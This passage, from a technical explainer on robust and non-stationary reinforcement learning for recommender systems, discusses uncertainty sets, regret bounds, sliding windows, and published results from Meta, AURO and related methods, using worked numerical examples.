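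Many real causes also change the transitions in several states at once. A holiday, for example, may make both new users and regulars quicker to leave. A rectangular set lets each state's transitions vary independently, so it can combine holiday behavior for new users with ordinary behavior for regulars. Its worst case can therefore be worse than anything that could happen.

Keeping the ties between states can make it intractable to compute even the worst-case value of one fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves this using a map of places joined by one-way roads. The only reward comes from being at the starting place, so the worst transitions keep a traveller away from it for as long as possible. For each place, the probabilities of moving into it from all places must add up to 1. Under this constraint, the average time between visits to the start can't exceed the number of places on the map. The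 worst-case value reaches its theoretical minimum only if some route passes through every place once before returning. Computing that value therefore shows whether such a route exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem. No known method solves this problem quickly on every map.

Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the two rectangular kinds of set are the only ones that Bellman-type equations can handle in general. Even with an s-rectangular set, the best policy may need memory if the set is not convex, meaning that it leaves out some mixtures of its members. In one example from the 2026 notes, one of two buttons always leads to a reward, and the policy has to be chosen without knowing which. The best policy without memory tosses a coin each time, which is worth 4.9 when γ is 0.95. Remembering the result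 of the first press raises that to 9.3.

### The same radius for every item

Developers rarely have a separate range for each item. They usually estimate the transition probabilities from data and include all probabilities within a certain radius of the estimate. Using the same radius for every item is convenient, but it gives the wrong answer in the invented example.

A total variation radius of 0.17 around the period-one probabilities is just large enough to include those of period two. It allows the probability of staying to fall to 0.80 after B, but also to 0.81 after A. The worst cases are then 5.0 for B and 4.3 for A, so the robust policy shows B. In period two, B earns the guaranteed 5.0, but A would have earned 14.5. Changing the radius doesn't help, because both probabilities fall by the same number of points and B's higher reward per showing keeps it ahead at every radius.

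Another common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages ln(P/P⁰) over the outcomes of the new distribution P, where P⁰ is the estimate. Finding the worst distribution within a radius δ might seem to require a search over all distributions. As Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, explain, it reduces to a search over a single number λ:

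worst expected value = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ ln E[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ }

The expectation uses the estimated probabilities, and the exponential gives extra weight to next states with low value. In the example, a KL radius of 0.225 is just large enough to include B's fall to 0.80. The same radius allows A to fall to 0.83, where A is worth 4.7, so B is again the robust choice.

KL sets have another weakness when a recommender is trained in a deterministic simulator. The divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P⁰. If users never leave in the simulator, a KL set around it contains no model in which they leave, however large the radius. A total variation set does contain such models, but with equal radii it gives A and B the same floor, so B again ranks higher because of its reward.

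The first calculation led to A because its ranges already reflected the knowledge that B was the riskier item. A robust method can't supply that knowledge, which has to come from past changes or from someone who understands the product.

### Robust planning at Meta

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied a robust MDP to a problem close to recommendation. Their system at Meta chooses a high or low density of ads for each session. Showing more ads earns more immediately but may reduce how much people use the platform. The researchers chose a robust model because users change over time. In their data, average session time differed between morning and afternoon for every type of session start, such as a manual refresh or a cold start of the app.

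One method uses an uncertainty set whose worst case is easy to compute. The learning target becomes r + γV(s') − γδ‖w‖, where δ is the set's radius and ‖w‖ measures the size of the network's weights. Training with the last term took hardly any longer than training without it, while another robust method took about 50 times as long.

To test it, they trained on data from before noon on a single day and evaluated on data from that afternoon. Their score, AUCC, is higher when a model better identifies sessions where extra advertisements earn a lot with little loss of engagement.

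| Method | Score, morning (training) | Score, afternoon (test) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network | 0.777 | 0.729 |
| Same network, not robust | 0.785 | 0.696 |
| T-learner, a causal-learning baseline | 0.644 | 0.575 |

The robust network loses a little in the morning and gains more in the afternoon, as hoped. But this is one split of one day, and there is reason to doubt that robustness explains the gain. The penalty γδ‖w‖ is the same for every state and action, and in a task that doesn't end, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, as Grand-Clément notes. In the simplest, linear version of the method, the robust values would therefore rank the two advertising levels in the same order as the ordinary values. The gain may come from the penalty's effect on neural network training, or from chance.

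The live results don't show whether the robust term helps either, because no group used an ordinary network without it. Meta deployed a simpler decision-tree model that imitates the robust network to choose sessions in which to reduce advertisements, and compared it over three weeks with choosing sessions at random. Time spent rose by 0.10 percent with the model and 0.08 percent with random choice. The value of the advertisements fell by 0.002 percent with the model and 0.25 percent with random choice. This is good evidence that the model chooses sessions better than chance.

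### Training across many simulators

A developer can also build several simulators with different transition probabilities and train one policy in all of them. This is called domain randomisation. Adding noise during training, as in the walking-robot experiments, is a simple form of it. Developers usually aim for the policy with the best average result across the simulators, which may not be the one with the best worst-case result.

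Suppose a developer has 15 simulators of the invented platform. If 14 behave like period one and one like period two, always showing B earns 14.6 on average and always showing A earns 14.5, so training for the average selects B. If two of the 15 behave like period two, B's average drops to 13.9, so training for the average selects A. Training for the worst case selects A in both situations. The result of training for the average therefore depends on how many simulators of each kind the developer builds, while the result of training for the worst case depends only on the most extreme simulator, even if that simulator is a bad model of the platform.

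*Sim2Rec* (2023) is the main example from recommendation. It builds a set of simulators with varied patterns of user behaviour, then trains one component to infer which pattern a user follows and a policy to choose recommendations based on that inference. The paper reports significant improvements in synthetic environments and at the ride-hailing company DidiChuxing.

Sim2Rec's policy can treat users differently once it has inferred how they behave, so it need not be a single compromise between the simulators. It probably still works best when real users resemble some of the simulated ones.

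More recent work has focused on making each simulator more realistic. *SimRec* (2026) trains a conversational recommender against a simulated user that is given only its current need and responds to each recommendation by describing what the item lacks. This avoids two known faults: simulators given the target item tend to reveal it in the conversation, and those that reconstruct a full user profile can drift from the original need.

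A collection of simulators may still contain nothing like the real users, and *UserArena* (2026) provides a rare check. It took two ranking policies that a shopping platform had already compared in a live test and compared them again on 10,000 simulated users. The best simulator, OPTD, reproduced 71 percent of the real difference in click-through rate, and five others reproduced between 0.4 and 30 percent. Two general-purpose language models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the difference.

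The first six simulators varied, but users responded too weakly in all of them. Packer and colleagues' policies did worse outside their training range, so a policy trained on only those six might gain little from their variety. Adding the two language models would have put the real effect inside the range, though matching one difference in clicks doesn't mean that the transition probabilities are right.

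### Penalties where the logs are thin

Some offline recommenders are cautious in another way. They subtract a penalty from the predicted reward when the world model is unsure of its prediction. Zhang and Liu (2024), in *ROLeR*, give the reward that the earlier method DORL uses:

r = r̂ − λ_U · P_U + λ_E · P_E

Here r̂ is the average prediction of several world models, and P_U is the largest variance that any of them gives for the user's response to the item. The constants λ_U and λ_E weight their respective terms. The uncertainty term steers the policy away from items with little data behind the models' predictions. By itself, this would favour popular items, since they make up most of the log. The last term counters this by adding reward in states where the old policy had spread its choices widely.

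ROLeR measures uncertainty without needing several models. It finds the logged users who most resemble the current one, infers the current user's response to an item from theirs, and applies a larger penalty the less similar those users are. DARLR, which Zhang and colleagues published a year later, bases its penalty on how well its chosen reference users represent the current user.

These penalties protect against prediction errors caused by a lack of data, which Wibowo and colleagues treat separately from a change in the transitions. Suppose a log from period one contains 100,000 showings of B. The estimate of 0.97 is then almost exact, so a penalty for scarce data would be close to zero and the policy would keep showing B in period two. If the log contained only a few showings of B, the penalty might make the policy show A instead. That would help in period two, but only by luck, because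 the same penalty would have counted against A if A had been the rarer item.

DORL's variance can also be high for an item that appears thousands of times in the log, because people's responses to it differ. More data won't reduce that part of the penalty.

### Does the set contain the future?

A robust policy's guarantee covers only the transitions in its set. Grand-Clément shows that if a set built from data has a 95 percent chance of containing the true transitions, the policy has at least a 95 percent chance of earning its worst-case value or more. But this assumes the true transitions are fixed and produced the data. After 1,000 showings of B in period one, a 95 percent range for the probability of staying would run from about 0.96 to 0.98. The probability in period two, 0.80, is far outside that range, and more data from period one would only narrow it.

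An operator could base the range of transition probabilities used in training on the largest changes in past records, for example over several years of holidays. Estimation error is the wrong basis for a policy meant to withstand changed transitions. Past records work for causes that recur, but when a new competitor opens, the operator has to guess the effect or use evidence from another market.

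The guess doesn't have to be very accurate. With A's floor at 0.95, A is the robust choice whenever B's floor is below about 0.93. If the range for B had stopped at 0.90, the platform would still have shown A and been protected from B's fall to 0.80. The formal guarantee for B would not have held, because 0.80 was outside the range.

### The price of caution

The robust choice gave up only 5 percent of the best value in period one because A was nearly as good as B. If B earned 2 per showing instead of 1.2, the same ranges would still lead to A, with a worst case of 10.3 against 8.3 for B, but the platform would give up 43 percent of the best value in period one. Choosing A would then raise the average value only if period two applied to more than about 64 percent of users. Someone who thought period two unlikely could reasonably consider the robust policy too cautious.

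Large rectangular sets make this worse because they allow every item in the catalogue to have its worst-case transitions at once. Using smaller ranges for well-understood items helps, and so does preserving the dependence between actions, as in the example of the two rivals.

Researchers have also tried to make the set less rigid. A version studied by He and colleagues replaces its hard boundary with a penalty that grows with distance from the estimated transitions, so extreme transitions matter only if they do enough harm to outweigh the penalty. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that keeping the set's radius fixed can make training unstable or the policy too conservative, and adjusts the radius during training. With both methods, someone must still decide how much caution is worthwhile, and choosing the size of the penalty raises the same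 problem as choosing the size of the set.

### How much data robust learning needs

Learning an ordinary policy within ε of the best value takes a number of samples per state-action pair proportional to 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithms. Robust learning has to prepare for a set of many environments, and whether it needs more samples depends on the kind of set, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

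With total variation sets, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, and sometimes less. Wang and colleagues give the best possible rate as

1 / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × min{1/δ, 1/(1 − γ)}

With γ at 0.95 and δ at 0.17, this is about 3.4 times smaller than the ordinary rate. This is probably because a planner who must allow for losing an extra 17 percent of users at every step has little reason to look far ahead, so distant consequences need less precise estimates. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the best possible rates for total variation sets when the goal is undiscounted long-run average reward.

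KL sets can require far more data, because the worst case may depend on outcomes that rarely occur. Wang and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on this requirement that depend on the smallest positive transition probability. In the invented example, that is the 2 percent chance of leaving after A in period one. With a KL radius of 0.225, the limits are about 6 and 34 times the ordinary requirement, ignoring constant factors. If the smallest probability were instead 0.026 percent, the rate of follows in Xue and colleagues' data, the limits would be about 10 and 1,800 times. With limits this far apart, nobody yet knows how much data a KL set would require for such a platform.

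These results also assume that the learner can sample any action in any state any number of times. He et al. study the harder case, in which a system learns only from the states it reaches while running. The system may learn almost nothing about a state that is rare in training but becomes common after the shift. They measure this mismatch by the largest ratio of a state's frequency under the shifted transitions to its frequency in training, and prove that the experience needed grows with that ratio. If the ratio is unbounded, learning can take exponentially long.

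The problem disappears if the worst possible outcome is a move to an inescapable state that gives no reward, since a policy has nothing to learn there. "Gone" is such a state, so the invented example is one of the easy cases. A platform whose users become weary but stay is a harder case, because it would need to know what to show weary users before it had data on many of them.

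## Can a policy keep up with transitions that go on changing?

A robust policy follows the same rule whatever happens. A system can instead keep learning after deployment and change its rule as its users change. Its designers must then decide how far back its data should go, because old records are plentiful but describe how users used to behave.

### How much old data to keep

Suppose the probability of staying after B falls steadily from 0.97 to 0.80 over 17 weeks, as in an earlier example. A small platform records what a user did after B in 1,000 sessions a week, with one record per session, so the probability falls by 0.00001 per session. The platform estimates this probability by averaging the records from the last W sessions.

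The estimate has a random error of about √(0.97 × 0.03)/√W, or 0.17/√W. It is also too high by W × 0.00001/2, because the average record in the window is W/2 sessions old.

| Window W | Random error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions | 0.0170 | 0.0005 | 0.0175 |
| 660 sessions | 0.0066 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 |
| 5,000 sessions | 0.0024 | 0.0250 | 0.0274 |

The total is lowest at about 660 sessions, or between four and five days of data. Even then it is about 0.01, roughly twice the 0.0045 gap between B's original probability of 0.97 and the point where A becomes the better item. The platform will therefore sometimes show the wrong item, but these mistakes lose little value. The estimate lags by 330 sessions, during which the probability falls by only 0.0033. When the probability is that far below the switching point, showing B loses less than 4 percent of the available value.

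The smallest achievable error is proportional to the cube root of the drift per session. If the platform had a million such sessions a week, the drift per session would be 1,000 times smaller and the best total error ten times smaller, about 0.001. A large platform can therefore track its average user quite well, but having more sessions overall doesn't help it track one person, who supplies only a few records.

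A short window also responds quickly to a sudden fall. If the probability dropped to 0.80 overnight, the mean of the last 660 sessions would fall below the switching point after about 18 new sessions, on average. A mean that included 100,000 old sessions would take about 2,700 new sessions.

But once the platform shows only A, it stops collecting records of B and won't detect it if users become willing to stay again. Checking whether the probability has returned to 0.97 takes about 30 showings of B, by the sample-size formula used earlier for detection. If it hasn't, each showing loses about 2.3 points, so the check loses 68 points, roughly the value of five users. This loss is trivial for a large platform but adds up if thousands of items need checking every week.

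### Measuring how well a system keeps up

The usual measure is dynamic regret, which compares a system with a benchmark that changes along with its users. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define it over T steps as

dynamic regret = Σ (ρ*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the system's expected reward at step t. The benchmark ρ*_t is the long-run average reward that the best policy would earn if the transition probabilities and rewards stayed as they were at step t.

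The theory limits the total change with a variation budget. For transitions it is

B_P = Σ_t max over (s,a) of Σ_s' |P_(t+1)(s'|s,a) − P_t(s'|s,a)|

A separate budget, B_r, covers rewards. In the invented example, the probability of staying falls by 0.17 and the probability of leaving rises by 0.17, so the shift uses 0.34 of the transition budget whether it takes one night or 17 weeks.

The budget measures how much the transitions change, not how hard the change is to predict. If users behaved as in period one every weekday and as in period two every weekend, the cycle would use 0.68 a week, or about 35 a year. Adding the day of the week to the state would reduce the budget used to zero.

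Cheung and colleagues also assume that the system can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, and call the longest such time the diameter. The invented example violates this assumption because users who leave never return. A platform whose users come back after a few days could satisfy it.

### Windows, restarts and the limit on both

When transitions don't change, a common approach is optimism. The system finds the transition probabilities consistent with its data and follows the policy that would be best under the most favorable of them. An item with few records has a wide range of plausible probabilities, so the system tries it. Adding a sliding window seems a natural way to handle change. As old records of B drop out of the window, the range for B widens and the system tries B again.

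Cheung and colleagues show that this combination can fail. Suppose a platform can try to win back lapsed users by email, which works only on weekdays, or by phone notification, which works only at weekends. If it happened to send emails only at weekends and notifications only on weekdays, its window would contain no successes. Lapsed users would then look almost impossible to win back, even though one of the two messages would have worked on any given day. In such cases the diameter of the estimated model can grow in proportion to the window's length, however small the true diameter is.

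Their remedy, confidence widening, also treats as plausible some transition probabilities slightly outside the range the recent data support, so the system can still plan to win users back. A second algorithm adjusts the method as it runs and achieves the same rate of regret without knowing the variation budgets.

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses restarts instead of a window. Its algorithm learns optimistic estimates of each action's value and periodically discards what it has learned. Its regret grows more slowly with T. The table omits logarithmic factors and assumes that the variation budget stays fixed as T grows.

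| Setting and method | Growth of regret | Steps needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Constant transitions, optimism | √T | 4 times as many |
| Changing transitions, restarts | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| Changing transitions, window with widening | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |

The window calculation shows roughly where T^(2/3) comes from. If a budget B is spread evenly over T steps, the drift per step is B/T, and the best achievable error is proportional to (B/T)^(1/3). If each step loses reward in proportion to that error, the total loss is proportional to T × (B/T)^(1/3), which equals B^(1/3) T^(2/3). Mao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower rate when the change has no known structure.

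If the total change in the transitions, B, is fixed, change must become rarer or smaller as the number of steps, T, grows. If users keep changing at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to T. In the worst case, the average regret per step then never falls below a level set by (B/T)^(1/3), so a policy can't fully catch up. Because of the cube root, halving the remaining loss would require users to change eight times more slowly.

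These rates account for data but not computing time, which can also be a problem. A change in one transition can alter the value of every state that leads to it, so a system that keeps exact values may have to recompute many of them. *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* (2022) points out that finding the best parameters for a neural network is computationally intractable, so a useful bound on dynamic regret isn't achievable. It uses a weaker measure, based on how much small adjustments to the parameters could still improve the model.

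### When many transitions change together

The lower limit applies to arbitrary change, but real causes often affect many items at once. Dam (2025), in *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a wave of popularity that alters the preferences of many kinds of user together. The model writes the change in transition probabilities at each step as a sum of K patterns plus occasional shocks:

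P_(t+1) − P_t = Σ_k u_k(t) v_k w_k + shocks

For each pattern k, v_k gives the states and actions it affects, w_k gives the next states that become more or less likely, and u_k(t) is its strength at time t. If the number of patterns, K, is much smaller than the number of state-action pairs, the system has far fewer quantities to track. It can also forecast the strengths from their recent values.

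Dam proves a regret bound that includes terms multiplying the variation budgets by the longest time the algorithm keeps one policy. The bound grows like √T, as it does when transitions are constant, only if those terms stay small.

The basic trade-off also remains under this structure. Only one item's transitions change in the invented example, so it already fits the model with K equal to 1, and the window calculation still applies. The structure helps when many items change together, because records of one item then help to estimate the others.

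Forecasting can help even with a single item. If the decline is steady, fitting a straight line to the records removes the lag, but it roughly doubles the random error for a window of the same length. The line will also overshoot when the trend ends.

### How standard algorithms recover

The grid-world experiment by Wibowo and colleagues also shows how well neural networks recover while they continue to learn. An agent that can see only its surroundings has to reach a target, and obstacles begin to move during training. The researchers tested DQN, PPO and a third standard algorithm, A2C.

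| Algorithm | Success rate before | Average success rate after | Success rate at the end | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.958 | 0.804 | 0.912 | 0.837 |
| A2C | 0.813 | 0.585 | 0.436 | 0.446 |
| PPO | 0.734 | 0.458 | 0.404 | 0.386 |

The recovery score runs from 0 to 1:

score = √(M × E) / [1 + (t/150)(1 − g)(1 − E)]

E is the success rate at the end, and g is the rise from the lowest point to the end. The recovery time t is the number of episodes until the agent reaches a 90 percent success rate. If the agent never reaches it, t is 150, the number of episodes after the change. If the agent didn't need to recover, t is 0. M is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it.

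Oddly, when two agents perform equally well after the change, that adjustment gives the higher score to the one that lost more. For two agents that both average 0.6 afterward, M is 0.69 if the agent averaged 0.9 before the change and 0.60 if it averaged 0.6. DQN still comes first without the score, because it ended only 5 percent below its earlier average, while A2C and PPO ended about 45 percent below theirs.

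Wibowo and colleagues also report the immediate effect of each change, but they measure success rate as a moving average over 50 episodes. One episode can change that average by at most 0.02, so the near-zero effects they found are uninformative. Some of the lasting loss may also be unavoidable, since moving obstacles probably make the task harder. A comparison with an agent trained with moving obstacles from the start would have shown how much of the loss was unavoidable.

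The ranking depended on what the researchers changed. A2C scored highest when they moved the agent's starting position, and PPO scored highest when they shifted its observations. DQN led again when they changed the rewards, scoring 0.657 against PPO's 0.544.

That last result conflicts with an earlier study, *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues found that PPO recovered from gradually changing rewards while DQN failed completely. They blamed DQN's unsystematic exploration and its replay buffer, the stored past experience it keeps learning from. When they used the timing of the changes to adjust both, DQN became much more stable.

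A replay buffer is a kind of sliding window, so its best size depends on how fast the environment changes. The two studies' results may therefore differ as much because of their settings and tasks as because of their algorithms. Neither study supports a general claim that DQN or PPO is better at keeping up with changing transitions.

Steinparz and colleagues also gave agents extra reward for visiting situations that a learned model predicted badly, so that the agents would explore whatever had changed. This helped PPO recover even from severe shifts. It may work less well with real users, whose responses are never fully predictable. The extra reward could keep drawing a recommender towards items with uncertain responses even if nothing had changed.

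### Recognising conditions instead of relearning them

A policy doesn't have to relearn conditions that return. It can take an estimate of the hidden parameter as an extra input and choose its actions accordingly. A common design uses a context encoder, a network that turns recent history into a short list of numbers that the policy takes as input. The policy can then change its behavior without changing its parameters.

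In the earlier holiday example, one departure after B raised the probability of a holiday from 50 to 87 percent. A policy that received this estimate could switch to A for the next user without retraining. But it would already need to have learned what to do on a holiday, so it might respond wrongly to a cause that was absent from its training, such as a new rival.

Training an encoder can also require information that a platform doesn't have. ESCP, for example, uses the true hidden parameters during training. When Xue and colleagues tested it on recommendations, they had to use a measure of each user's activity instead, which may have put ESCP at a disadvantage.

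### How AURO works

Xue and colleagues' own method, AURO, isn't designed to identify the hidden parameter. An existing model gives each candidate video seven scores. AURO's action is a list of seven weights, which a ranking formula combines with the scores to select the videos.

AURO adds a network φ that turns the state s into a summary φ(s), which the policy and the value estimate receive along with the state. The summary should reflect how well the policy is currently doing. The reasoning is that almost any harmful change in users will lower the policy's value, so value can serve as a general signal of change. A general signal seemed useful because the paper reported no clear pattern in user behaviour across dates or hours that could be turned into hand-written rules.

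To train φ, AURO takes 256 states from its replay buffer, ranks them by estimated value and divides them into four groups. It then minimises

J(φ) = Σ_i [ Σ_(j in the same group as i) ‖φ(s_i) − φ(s_j)‖² − Σ_(j in other groups) ‖φ(s_i) − φ(s_j)‖² ]

This pulls together the summaries of states with similar values and pushes the others apart. Because the value estimates change during training, AURO keeps a moving average of each group's centre to stop the summaries from changing abruptly. The policy's training objective also adjusts φ.

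The summary depends only on the recorded state, so φ would treat engaged users the same way in periods one and two of the invented example until AURO retrained on new data. It can react sooner only if the shift also changes the recorded state, for example by adding a run of skipped videos.

A fall in value also doesn't reveal its cause, and a low value might simply describe a user who rarely returns under any conditions.

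AURO's other new component is guarded exploration. It trains several estimates of an action's value and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. Starting from the policy's chosen weights, it generates six alternatives in the direction that most increases μ + βσ, which favours actions whose estimated value is high or uncertain. It then picks the alternative with the highest μ. This avoids alternatives with low average estimates, but the estimates come from past data, so this check may be least reliable just after a shift.

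### Do AURO's gains come from handling change?

Xue and colleagues first tested AURO in KuaiSim, where they changed the probabilities of leaving and returning in each session. The figures below are averages over five runs, taken after 20,000 of 50,000 training steps. RLUR is an earlier method for improving retention, and TD3 is the standard algorithm that AURO builds on.

| Method | Days until return | Users returning the next day |
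|---|---|---|
| AURO | 1.53 | 82.4% |
| RLUR | 1.71 | 76.5% |
| ESCP | 1.71 | 76.4% |
| TD3 | 1.77 | 73.8% |
| AURO without the value-based loss for φ | 1.67 | 77.6% |
| AURO without the state summary | 1.80 | 73.2% |
| AURO without exploration | 1.87 | 70.8% |

AURO's lead over RLUR is larger than the spread between runs, which was 0.06 days for AURO and 0.11 for RLUR. But removing exploration hurt AURO most, and exploration also helps when users never change. AURO's reward depends on how soon the user returns and arrives only once a session, so a learner needs to try many actions to find out which ones bring people back. Without exploration, AURO did worse than TD3, which explores by adding random noise to its actions.

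Each session in the simulator draws its hidden parameter from the same distribution, so the mix of conditions stays constant over many sessions, and a policy can learn to do well across the mix. This is closer to training across many simulators than to following a trend, which would bring conditions the policy wasn't trained on. Xue and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison with the simulator's changes turned off, so their results don't show how much of AURO's lead depended on them.

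A test on MovieLens-1M comes closest to such a comparison, because it involved no deliberate change in users. The researchers converted film ratings into retention rewards and removed the exploration module. AURO scored 1.798 and RLUR 1.784. This suggests the state summary may help even without a shift, but the difference of 0.014 is smaller than the spreads of 0.032 and 0.060.

In the two-week live trial on the short-video platform, Xue and colleagues randomly assigned users to RLUR, AURO, TD3 or ESCP. The table gives changes relative to RLUR in parts per thousand (‰).

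| Measure | AURO | ESCP | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return rate averaged over 7 days | +0.138 ± 0.089 | +0.123 ± 0.073 | +0.041 ± 0.148 |
| Time spent in the app | +0.263 ± 0.181 | −0.115 ± 0.277 | −0.685 ± 0.297 |
| Click-through rate | +3.260 ± 0.332 | +0.703 ± 0.313 | +1.412 ± 0.619 |
| Comment rate | +8.392 ± 1.881 | −1.975 ± 1.204 | +1.715 ± 1.782 |

The gains are between one and two extra returns for every 10,000 and about one second of viewing time per hour. Such gains can matter to a platform with 25 million daily users, but neither is certain. If the margins are standard errors, chance could easily explain both. If they are 95 percent intervals, both gains are probably real but could be very small. The increases in clicks and comments are much clearer. AURO's retention was practically the same as ESCP's, although AURO did better on the other measures.

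The platform ranked and filtered AURO's selections again before users saw them, which may have diluted its effect. AURO's exploration module, the component that mattered most in the simulator, also isn't used at deployment, so it could have helped live users only through training.

The trial is good evidence that AURO's recommendations had different effects from RLUR's, but not that AURO adapted better. To show that, AURO's lead would have to grow when users' behaviour changed, and the published figures can't reveal this because they are averages over the whole two weeks. Xue and colleagues think AURO might fail if users suddenly became bored with the app and disliked everything it recommended, since AURO would never have seen that pattern.

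### Retraining in practice

In 2022, *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* described daily or weekly retraining as typical. To preserve long-term knowledge, some methods store old examples and others transfer knowledge from earlier versions of the model. The paper proposes forecasting how the next period's data would adjust the model. It argues that most change is gradual enough to predict in part, though if the future were unrelated to the past, training on a window of recent data would be the best one could do.

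How often to retrain and how much data to use are separate choices. In the example with 1,000 sessions a week, weekly retraining lets up to 0.01 of extra drift error build up before the next update, enough to double the total error. Daily retraining limits the extra error to about 0.0014. But if each estimate used only one day's 143 sessions, its random error would be 0.014, more than the total error of the best window. The platform should therefore retrain daily on several days of data.

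Frequent retraining is riskier for a policy trained by reinforcement learning than for a model that only predicts clicks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. Each new policy also changes the data used to train the next one, which can lead to the cycles described earlier. A detector could trigger retraining only when users seem to have changed, but it would sometimes raise false alarms or respond late.

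Retraining can also follow short-lived changes too closely. *ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a shopping platform's search system, which ranks products by predicted clicks and purchases and doesn't plan ahead. It found that features such as an item's recent click rate fluctuated from day to day but drifted little over time. If most change is like this, a model that adapts fully to yesterday's data will often be wrong today.

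One method creates several altered copies of each training example. It shifts statistics such as click rates slightly, hides parts of the user's history and drops some categories. The model learns to give the copies similar internal representations, so that it relies less on details that fluctuate. It must also reconstruct the original features, which stops it from discarding what distinguishes one user from another.

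On a 40-day log, the method raised the AUC for predicting the next period's clicks by an average of 0.93 percent over ordinary incremental training, and the AUC for purchases by 0.69 percent. In a two-week live experiment, the value of goods sold per user rose by 2.33 percent.

The ordinary model's accuracy for the next hour fell sharply when a major promotion began during the experiment. The new model's accuracy fell less and recovered sooner, although the platform didn't retrain it more often. This is more direct evidence of coping with change than AURO's two-week averages, but it comes from a single promotion.
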